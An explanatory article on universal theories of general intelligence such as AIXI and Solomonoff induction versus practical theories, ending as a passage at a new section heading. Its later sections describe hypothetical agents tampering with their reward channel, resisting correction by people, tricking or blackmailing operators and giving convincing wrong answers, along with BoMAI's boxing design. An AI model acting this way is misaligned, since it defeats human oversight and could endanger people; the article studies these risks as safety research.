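# Universal and practical theories of artificial general intelligence

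## What are universal and practical theories of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle the wide range of problems that people can, unlike a chess computer, which only plays chess. A theory of general intelligence is an attempt to explain what such a machine does when it performs well, and why. Researchers disagree about the form this theory should take.

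Some researchers want a universal theory, which defines the best agent across all the situations a computer could simulate, usually with no limit on how much the agent computes. The best-known example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Others want a practical theory, which describes a general learner with limited computation in enough detail that running or measuring the learner could show that the theory is wrong. The two groups share most of their vocabulary, much of which comes from work on universal theories.

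### The loop of action, observation and reward

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts. Its environment is everything it interacts with. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going for the agent. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, uses the same loop.

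*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the interaction between an agent and its environment with a game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero. If the coins are fair, one head turns up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so the player should always guess 1. If the coins land heads 80% of the time, two heads turn up in 64% of tosses and one head in only 32%, so a player who keeps track of the results should switch to guessing 2.

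The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on the history of all past actions, observations and rewards. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given any history and new action. Both rules can depend on the entire history. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next, but the universal theories do not.

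Legg and Hutter explain why they use reward instead of a stated goal by comparing the problem with testing animals. An experimenter can't tell a rat what to do, so the experimenter rewards some behaviour with food and lets the rat work it out. The same method suits a machine that may not understand language. Not everyone is satisfied with using reward, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents whose goals take forms other than a sum of rewards.

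"As much reward as it can" is vague without a time span. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) compares two agents. A steady agent earns 0.5 in every cycle, while an exploring agent averages 0.1 for 90 cycles as it looks for something better, and then earns 1 in every cycle. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the exploring agent leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000. The simplest version of AIXI sets the time span by giving the agent a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles.

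The best policy is easy to define when the environment is known and the agent's lifetime is fixed. If there are finitely many actions and observations, a computer can in principle work through every possible future and pick the best first step. Hutter (2003) remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this is unimpressive, because the unrealistic assumption of a known environment has removed the difficulty. The problem is hard when the agent does not know which environment it is in.

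### Programs, universal machines and computability

Universal theories deal with the unknown environment by treating every possible environment as a program. A program is a finite string of bits that instructs a machine. The standard mathematical model of such a machine is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. According to Legg, an ordinary computer would be equivalent to a universal Turing machine if it had infinite memory and never broke down.

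A question is computable if some program halts with the right answer for every instance of it, and incomputable if no program does, however much time it has. The classic incomputable question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. The coin game is computable, even though no program can predict the result of a toss. Legg and Hutter restrict their theory to computable environments partly because a computer could not test an agent in any other kind, and partly because most other environments would have little structure for an agent to learn. They also see no evidence that the physical universe is uncomputable.

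Program length is a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no program much shorter than itself. Legg's thesis contains a one-line C program that prints 1s forever, and he estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long.

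*K* is incomputable. A very short program might print the string, but only after running for so long that nobody can tell whether it will ever finish. A search can therefore find shorter programs without ever establishing that it has found the shortest. The choice of universal machine changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program.

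### The universal prior

When asked for the next number after 1, 3, 5, 7, most people answer 9. Legg points out that the formula 2*n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) fits the same four numbers and gives 33. The four numbers don't rule out this formula, but it is more complicated, which counts against it under Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations. An older principle, from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that agrees with the data.

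Bayes' rule expresses such preferences as numbers. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, assigned before seeing any evidence, and multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. In Legg's example, a coin is double-headed, double-tailed or fair, with a prior of 1/3 each, and it lands heads four times in a row. This rules out the double-tailed coin. A double-headed coin gives four heads with certainty and a fair one with probability 1/16, so the evidence favours the double-headed coin by 16 to 1. Its probability is now 16/17, and the chance of a fifth head is 33/34.

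Equal priors work for three coins. They cannot work for infinitely many hypotheses, since equal shares of a total of 1 would all be zero. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a way to share out the total over all programs. Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine *U* with bits from coin flips, and ask how likely it is that its output begins with the string *x*. The answer is the universal prior:

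$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *p* is a program, ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits, and the sum includes every program whose output begins with *x*. Each extra bit halves the probability of producing a particular program by coin flips, hence the term 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>. Short programs therefore get most of the weight, in line with Occam's razor, but every program that fits the data gets some, because Epicurus's principle is to keep all hypotheses consistent with the observations.

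Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by dividing the prior probability of the string with that bit added by the prior probability of the string so far. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the predicted probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer. Whether the weights are well justified is still unsettled, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from that question.

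### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts. Its forecasts make no difference to what comes next, which suits an astronomer watching planets and does not suit a chess player. Hutter's step was to let the unknown programs take the agent's actions as input, and to add a search for the best action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

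The formula is easiest to read from the right. *q* is a program that acts as the environment. Given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*m*</sub>, it prints a list of observations *o* and rewards *r*. The last sum adds up the weights 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> of all programs that print a given list, and the total measures how plausible that list is. Every list must agree with what the agent has already seen. The square bracket contains the total reward from the current cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*.

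The alternating Σ and "max" signs on the left represent planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" reflects the assumption that the agent will then take the best available action. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it has to choose the next. The "arg max" returns the best action itself, not its expected reward.

When a program's output disagrees with the history, the program drops out of the sum and the remaining programs gain relative weight, so learning needs no separate mechanism. Environments that involve chance need no special treatment because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

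In a toy example, three programs have lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The agent then observes something that the 2-bit program could not have printed.

| Environment | Weight at the start | Probability after the observation | Reward for action A | Reward for action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit program | 1/4 | 0 | – | – |
| 3-bit program | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
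| 5-bit program | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

The surviving weights add up to 5/32. The 3-bit program has four fifths of that total and the 5-bit program one fifth, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and action B has 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent takes A. The simpler program has more influence on the choice, but the agent would take B if the 5-bit environment gave a reward of more than 4 for it.

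Suppose the agent now has two cycles, with the same rewards available in each. Whichever action it takes first, it can tell from the reward which environment it is in and then take the right action in the second cycle. Starting with A gives an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, while starting with B gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. An agent that chose A twice without looking at the result would expect only 1.6, so alternating between averaging and maximising adds 0.6.

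The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything more, so no program can compute the sum exactly. AIXI is instead limit-computable, which means a machine could keep improving its answer, but with no way to determine when the answer is final.

### The Legg-Hutter score

AIXI is one agent. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for all agents, and they started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula scores a policy π by its expected reward in every computable environment:

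$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

*E* is the set of computable environments, μ is one of them, and *V* is the policy's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so they don't need to fix a lifetime. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> gives more weight to environments with short descriptions.

The score weights environments by their complexity, measured by description length, and does not account for their difficulty. An extremely complex environment can still give full reward whatever the agent does, making every policy optimal.

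Simple arguments establish some of the rankings. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, also scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher than both.

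The crude learner also has gaps. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The learner's table has no column for the previous action, so the learner misses the pattern, though one with a longer table finds it. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one for sliding down. Only an agent that looks two steps ahead will choose to climb. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether a person would score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in input from human senses.

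AIXI has the highest possible score. This is not very surprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. The score is incomputable because it contains *K*. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition and leave building a practical test to later work.

### What makes a theory practical

A practical theory gives up some of this breadth to make a falsifiable prediction. It covers a restricted class of environments or programs, and it specifies how much memory the learner has and how many steps it may take before it must act. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) includes most of these requirements in its definition of AGI, under which a system is generally intelligent only relative to a specified family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a resource budget.

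In the coin game, for example, suppose an agent stores three counts, one for each possible number of heads, and always guesses the most frequent result so far. A theory might predict that, with coins that land heads 80% of the time, this agent will be guessing 2 after 200 tosses in at least 95 out of 100 runs. The class of environments is two coins with a fixed bias, and the agent's computational budget is three counters and a comparison. Anyone with a laptop can run the hundred trials, and if the agent ends up guessing 2 in only 90 of them, that would count against the theory.

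It is hard to think of an experiment that would count against AIXI in the same way. Somebody could find a mistake in a proof about it, or argue that maximising reward is a poor account of intelligence. But a machine's disappointing performance is not evidence for or against AIXI, because no machine runs AIXI. Hutter describes it as "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm. The coin counter can be refuted, but it is of almost no interest as a theory of general intelligence. A good practical theory has to cover far more than two coins and still make a claim that an experiment could overturn.

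The coin counter is also a small model, which in this dispute means a simple theory or experiment that one can understand completely. A small model need not be a neural network (a program that stores what it learns in many adjustable numbers), and "small" does not refer to how many of those numbers there are.

Most work falls between AIXI and the coin counter. Hutter's AIXI*tl* considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. These limits make it computable, but the computation grows in proportion to *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>, so adding one bit to *l* doubles it. Other researchers have restricted the programs much further and obtained agents that run on ordinary computers and learn small games.

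Legg, who did much to develop the universal theory, ended his thesis by considering how to make it more practical. He argued that a scaled-down AIXI should aim to predict sequences that a source with limited computing resources could generate, but he left open how best to describe that class of sequences. In 2012, Hutter described most AI research as working from the bottom up, by improving algorithms and widening their use, while his own starts from a general principle and looks for approximations to it. He suggested that truly intelligent machines might arrive when the two approaches meet in the middle.

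### From Solomonoff to the AGI mailing list

Solomonoff published his prior in 1964 as a method for predicting binary sequences. A year later, the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed program length as a measure of information. Hutter extended the theory to agents in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He then called the model AIξ and its rewards "credits", but the main idea was already complete. In the abstract, he identifies incomputability as the model's major drawback and proposes a version with limits on time and program length as a remedy. His 2005 book collected the definitions and proofs.

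The theory still has a place in current research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, describes universal AI as the far end of a continuum that runs through human-level AGI and superintelligence, and describes that end as theoretically well understood.

Doubts about AIXI's practical use came early. Hutter's website keeps an undated and unsigned extract from an AGI mailing list, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, in which one contributor takes the theory seriously but asks what an engineer could do with it, judging the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". AIXI may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. AIXI*tl* avoids that, but in essence it tries every program up to a given length before settling on the best.

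Some arithmetic supports that judgement. Legg's one-line program for printing 1s has 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits per character, and there are about 10<sup>67</sup> bit strings of that length. No computer could search through all of them, and a program with general intelligence would presumably be much longer.

Another message in the archive disputes the conclusion. Its writer accepts that the computing resources needed grow exponentially but says the exponent can be much smaller in practice than most people believe, small enough for human-level AGI on silicon. The writer calls this a personal estimate, and the extract contains no supporting calculation.

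## Why study an agent that nobody can build?

No computer will ever run AIXI. Researchers study it anyway because they think a solution with unlimited computation is a good first step towards one that needs less, and because an ideal agent sets a limit on what real machines can do. They can also prove things about the safety of an ideal agent that they cannot yet prove about a real one.

### Starting with unlimited computation

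In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that a machine can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no particular move has to follow any other.

The mathematician Claude Shannon described such a mechanism in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game counts as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position a value by assuming that it will choose the best move for itself and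 that its opponent will choose the move that hurts it most. This method, called minimax, gives a perfect first move.

Nobody could run the full search, because there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. So Shannon also described a version that needs less computation. It searches only some way ahead and judges the positions it reaches by simple measures such as the number of pieces left. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. By then, researchers had added ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move.

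In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the lesson to learning machines. He argues that people who can write a program for an infinitely fast computer understand what kind of work the problem requires, and can then look for a way to do it with less computation. Shannon supplied such a program for chess, which Poe had lacked, and on this view Solomonoff supplied one for prediction. A sceptical character in the dialogue adds that finding the more efficient method may require a conceptual revolution of its own.

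In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader called gjm objected that comparing Solomonoff induction to Shannon's chess algorithm is too favourable to Solomonoff induction. Shannon's full search is finite, and his version that needs less computation could run on machines of his time. Even a Victorian mechanical device could have searched a couple of moves ahead and beaten some beginners, which is enough to refute Poe. Solomonoff induction requires infinite computation, so a sceptic can still answer that no possible technology could run it.

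According to gjm, a method that needs infinite computation is only the first stage on the way to a practical method. The second stage is a method that needs an absurdly large but finite amount of computation, the third would need all the matter in the universe turned into computers, the fourth needs several orders of magnitude more computing power than anybody has, and the last runs on real hardware. Each stage may take as much insight as the one before, and Solomonoff completed only the first.

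Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the method computable, but it remains impractical for all but very short programs. At stage *N*, a computer runs every program of up to *N* bits for *N* steps and keeps those whose output agrees with the observations. This takes about *N* × 2<sup>*N*+1</sup> steps, so each extra bit roughly doubles the number of steps, as with AIXI*tl*. For *N* = 20, that is 42 million steps, which a laptop finishes in a moment. For *N* = 100, which is still too short to include Legg's one-line program for printing 1s, it is 2.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> steps. A machine that did 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 8 million years.

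The shortened method also has no guaranteed bound on its error. As gjm points out, the best explanation may be a short program that hasn't printed anything yet. The same obstacle makes *K* incomputable. The error can be bounded if programs that run longer also get less weight, but the method then approximates a different ideal from Solomonoff's.

Another commenter, John_Maxwell, doubted that chess is a typical case. One way to sort a list is to try every possible order until you find the sorted one. Ten items have 3.6 million orders and twenty have 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and fast sorting programs work nothing like this. A third commenter replied that even this wasteful method is a big improvement on not knowing how to sort at all.

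The reply is fair, but anyone who gives it concedes most of what matters to an engineer. Sorting a list by trying every order shows what counts as success but gives no hint of the fast methods, such as sorting two halves separately and merging them. In chess, by contrast, alpha-beta pruning speeds up the same search that Shannon described. The argument for starting with unlimited computation is strong if general intelligence resembles chess and much weaker if it resembles sorting, and we can't tell which it resembles from the history of chess.

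Mistakes in a theory that nobody can run may also go unnoticed for years, because mistakes in a program tend to show up when somebody runs it. For example, a philosopher might write a paper that uses a Greek letter for the "ideal goodness" of a chess move but never explains how to calculate it. A programmer who tried to implement it would discover the gap within a day. A theorist can catch some of these errors by asking whether an infinitely fast computer could follow the instructions. AIXI does well on this test because its formula defines every quantity once somebody has chosen the universal machine and the lifetime.

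A theorist who assumes unlimited computation may also assume away the hard part of a problem. Suppose the problem is how a program could design its own successor and be confident that the successor will keep the program's goals. With unlimited computation, the program could simulate the successor exactly and check. But a program must be larger than any program it simulates exactly, so each generation would be smaller than the last. The answer is correct but useless for the original aim of explaining how successors could improve. A better attempt also requires the program to be able to trust a successor whose exact behaviour it cannot predict.

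Hutter made a similar correction when he stopped assuming that the agent knows its environment. AIXI still leaves out other difficulties, including that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about.

### An upper limit on real machines

Forecasts of advanced AI usually extrapolate from current systems, but later systems may look nothing like them. In their report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues suggest also working down from the theoretical limit. They call a system superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Even this system would score below AIXI, which has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

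The limit also applies to learning. Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction mistakes of any method, averaged over all computable environments with the usual weights. More speed can't improve on that average, so even a superintelligence would need evidence before it could know things. Genewein and colleagues use this to argue that a superintelligence would not be omniscient.

AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart is a machine's design and training procedure together. Comparing AIXI with a machine that has already been trained is fair only if AIXI first receives the same training data.

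It is much less clear that the limit is useful. Genewein and colleagues compare universal AI with thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine. They offer the comparison as a concession, since practical algorithms that scale up are still hard to find and they acknowledge that universal theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

The comparison with thermodynamics may even be too generous, because engineers can calculate the limit on an engine's efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or half, of the heat into work. If the engine achieves 35%, its designers know they can improve it by at most 15 percentage points. AI developers can't measure the equivalent gap, because nobody can compute AIXI's score or the score of their own machine.

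Another problem is that AIXI is the best agent on average, and people may not care about that average. Suppose there are only two environments, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A generalist earns 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, for an average of 0.77. A specialist earns 0.3 and 0.9, for an average of 0.36. Anyone who needs an agent only for the second environment is still better off with the specialist. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but argue that AIXI must eventually win as the set becomes broader, provided it has seen all the same training data.

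One could also restrict the theory to tasks that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues warn that a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer approach is to choose a universal machine on which the interesting environments have short programs. That keeps every environment in the sum, but somebody has to decide which environments are interesting, and the theory does not help with that.

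Physics sets limits too. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information uses energy, and an experiment on a living organism cannot go faster than the organism responds. But Genewein and colleagues admit that none of these limits makes it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Similarly, AIXI supports the claim that intelligence has an upper limit, and perhaps that this limit is far above human ability, but it doesn't show what a machine partway to that limit could do.

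### An agent that intervenes in its own reward

An ideal agent can help safety researchers even if they don't use it as a design or a benchmark. Before anyone builds a very capable agent, they can use the ideal one to study whether such an agent would do something terrible in pursuit of reward.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would interfere with how its reward is delivered. The agent in the paper learns about its goal from what it observes, as a reinforcement learner does from reward. Suppose an operator types in a reward whenever a room is tidy, and the computer stores the number in a memory cell. The agent can attribute its rewards either to the tidy room or to the number in the cell, and both explanations fit everything it has seen so far. The operator intends the number to report on the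 state of the room, but no observation can refute the idea that the number itself is the goal.

An agent that plans well will want to find out which explanation is right, and it can do so by changing the number. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per cycle on average and the agent gives the memory-cell explanation a probability *p* of being true. If it is true, tampering earns 1 in every cycle. If it is false, the agent wastes one cycle and goes back to work. With *m* cycles left, tampering has the higher expected reward when

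$$p\,m + (1-p)\times 0.8\,(m-1) > 0.8\,m$$

This holds whenever more than 36 cycles remain for *p* = 0.1, or more than 3,996 for *p* = 0.001. Even an agent that thinks the memory-cell explanation is very unlikely will test it if enough cycles remain. The test will succeed, because the number in the cell is what the agent receives.

After that, the agent has a reason to keep control of the cell, and people who might want to correct the agent are a threat. Cohen and Hutter concluded in an article for the technology site The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

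The argument depends on six assumptions. Michael Cohen defends each one and discusses where it might fail in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" means existential risk).

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works | An agent that earns reward without trying to |
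| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | A pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to what a person would do |
| It has no strong bias against the memory-cell kind of explanation | A program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| Testing the explanations is possible and cheap | An agent that plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | An agent in a sealed room |
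| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win | Only if no agent ever becomes that advanced |

Cohen spends the most effort on the first assumption. Critics told him that agents trained by reward need not aim at reward, just as people do not spend their lives maximising dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out where reward comes from in each new game and then pursue that reward, a habit it could then apply elsewhere. He adds that people are born with many drives that they did not learn from reward, so they are a poor guide to how a pure reinforcement learner would behave.

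The reply shows that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. It is less convincing about what the agent will do in other situations, since an agent might learn to look for the source of reward in games and never consider tampering with the computer. Cohen thinks a capable agent would at least consider it.

Cohen estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, using figures he considers optimistic. The estimate accounts for the chance that laws or a powerful group will stop dangerous systems. The figures are his own judgements, and the paper's conclusion rests on plausible assumptions rather than a proof. Still, a reader who rejects the conclusion can say which assumption is wrong, and a designer can try to build a system for which one of them is false.

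### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

Three years earlier, Cohen had helped design an agent of that sort. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Unambitious" means the agent does not seek power in the outside world, and "asymptotically" means the proof covers only its long-run behaviour.

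BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. They interact in episodes with a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the remaining steps all get a reward of 0, and the episode ends before the door opens. BoMAI optimizes only for reward in the current episode. It could influence the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode's rewards are final, so any power it gained outside the room would come too late to increase them.

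The agent must also learn to do its job. At the start of each episode, it either follows the best plan according to its single most probable model of the world, or lets a human mentor choose all the actions for that episode. The probability of calling the mentor is

$$p_{exp} = \min\{1,\ \eta\times IG\}$$

where *IG* is the information that BoMAI expects to gain from watching the mentor and η is a constant. When the probability is below 1, *IG* equals *p*<sub>exp</sub>/η. BoMAI calls the mentor with probability *p*<sub>exp</sub>, so it expects to gain at least *p*<sub>exp</sub><sup>2</sup>/η from the episode. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much information it can ever gain. The sum of *p*<sub>exp</sub><sup>2</sup> over all episodes must therefore be finite, and the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero.

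Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and they call this human-level intelligence. The proof assumes that the models BoMAI considers include the true environment and a correct description of the mentor's behavior. This makes the agent impossible to run, since it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

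Even in the sealed room, BoMAI could be unsafe if it believed that its reward was whatever ended up in the computer's memory. It might then trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the memory. As in the tidy-room example, the evidence fits this model and the intended one equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues use the prior to decide between them. Each model has unlimited memory for calculations between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during one. Its prior weight is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1.

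A model in which the outside world keeps changing during an episode has to store that world, so it should need more cells. Ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024 when β = 0.5, and by ten billion when β = 0.1. The models that keep significant weight should therefore be those in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to interfere with it.

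Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually settling permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As evidence for the assumption, they found that among successful programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This shows that the assumption can be tested, but modeling small games is very different from modeling the world outside a room.

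The proof also doesn't cover BoMAI's behavior before it stabilizes. In the AAAI 2020 version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter make only informal claims about this period. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also consider that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat this blackmail by doing nothing after leaving the room.

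A well-behaved BoMAI might still give bad answers. It earns reward for convincing the operator, and a convincing answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can work on this problem by trial and error, because it does not endanger anyone outside the room.

BoMAI's designers call it "wildly intractable" but justify studying it by repeating the chess argument that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, before minimax. The argument has the same weakness here as before. It also overlooks a safety risk, because a weaker chess program only loses more games, while a practical version of BoMAI that approximated the prior badly might no longer have the one feature that makes it safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats the result and claims that no other single algorithm has been proved both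 to reach human-level intelligence and to lack ambition.

The design has already had one practical use. It shows that, to get this kind of safety, developers would have to confine the operator to a sealed room and accept an agent that plans only to the end of an episode. Cohen expects few developers to build such rooms unless a law requires it.

### AIXI Labs and the demand for efficient algorithms

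AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation, has made this kind of work into a research programme. Its founders see most AI research as either mathematically clean but narrow, or practical but too opaque for safety analysis. They want methods that are general enough to describe powerful agents and still allow proofs. They plan to study risks and remedies in variants of AIXI, then adapt the promising remedies to agents built on language models and test them there.

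AIXI Labs mainly aims to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic, so that a pause in development becomes more likely if the danger is real, and to build prototypes of safer agents, starting from Cohen's work on cautious variants of AIXI. It expects the prototypes to succeed only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and the safety problem is fairly easy, and its founders are not sure of either.

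They argue that they need a general theory because of traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo. Textbook reinforcement learning often assumes that the agent can recover from anything, so it can try every action and learn from the results. An agent that can disable its operators cannot safely learn that way, so it has to generalise about dangers it has never experienced. Cole Wyeth, one of the founders, provisionally takes the "modest stance" that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express this problem.

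AIXI Labs would prefer to study algorithms that are both efficient and provably correct if they existed for such broad classes of environments. But it considers it too restrictive to demand "worst-case tractability", which means that an algorithm is fast even on the hardest problem in its class. For example, nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest delivery route for every possible set of addresses, but delivery companies plan good routes every day. AI has always relied on learned shortcuts of this kind, and a safety theory that allowed only provably efficient algorithms would require replacing deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

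This is a good reason not to insist on worst-case guarantees, but it doesn't yet justify choosing AIXI, because there are other options. A practical theory can describe a learner that relies on shortcuts, state the environments in which it should work, and measure how often it does. A proof about AIXI also doesn't cover these shortcuts, which may cause a real system's failures. AIXI Labs intends to address this by experiment, so the programme's value depends on whether results about the ideal agent predict how real agents behave.

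Some readers of the announcement worried that the research would help people build dangerous agents. AIXI Labs replied that the concern has some basis and mentioned a startup that wants to create AIXI. It added that all useful alignment research carries some of this risk, and that engineers usually achieve new capabilities before theorists can explain them. AIXI Labs does not plan to train language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, advise against it.

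### Reward as a signal

The founders of AIXI Labs believe that agents trained by reward over long periods become more like AIXI as they become more powerful, although they say that this claim needs a more rigorous basis. A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that one can define, in theory, a series of agents that approach AIXI, but sees little reason to expect that the systems companies train will follow such a series.

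AIXI's goal is reward itself, whereas developers use reward to signal what they want and change it when it produces the wrong behaviour. The commenter therefore finds Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's result unsurprising, because their agents solve a problem in which reward never had to communicate anything, and so they ignore what it was meant to communicate. Advanced AI has to solve something closer to an assistance game, in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is and the machine has to learn it from them.

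Cohen and his co-authors also reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about assistance games. The commenter objects that they oddly combine a machine that has unlimited learning ability with a person who communicates in the crudest possible way. The machine's awareness that its information passes through hardware should not make assistance games fail either, since people know that everything they learn about others comes through their eyes and ears, and they still learn what others want.

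Current practice gives the objection some support. Developers first train a system on a huge amount of data and then reward it in short episodes, through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. People can judge a short episode easily, and the shared data makes it easier to predict how the system will behave in new situations. The commenter expects developers to keep these features because they make reward work as a signal, and to move to longer tasks only if reward continues to work.

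Short episodes and a protected reward channel are also the main features of BoMAI. Cohen and the commenter therefore agree on much of what keeps a reward-trained agent safe, but disagree about whether developers will give up those safeguards. In the tidy-room example, an agent with *p* = 0.1 leaves the memory cell alone if it has 30 cycles left and tampers with it if it has 40. Cohen expects many people to want agents that plan far ahead. If no law prevents it, he sees a 97% chance that at least ten developers will eventually run very advanced agents of this kind without guarding against the danger he describes.

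The commenter describes a result that would be more persuasive than either side's expectations. Researchers would build a series of agents, starting with short episodes as real development did, with each agent better than the last at learning what people want. If a later agent stopped responding to the signal and pursued the reward itself, the theory would have shown how systems like today's could turn into something like AIXI.

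## What do the theorems say against universal theories?

Most of the theorems that count against AIXI come from the people who built the theory. Hutter co-wrote most of the papers, and Legg wrote another. The theorems concern whether a machine could approach AIXI, whether AIXI is objectively the best agent, whether a simple computable method could rival it, and whether it could be part of the world it acts in.

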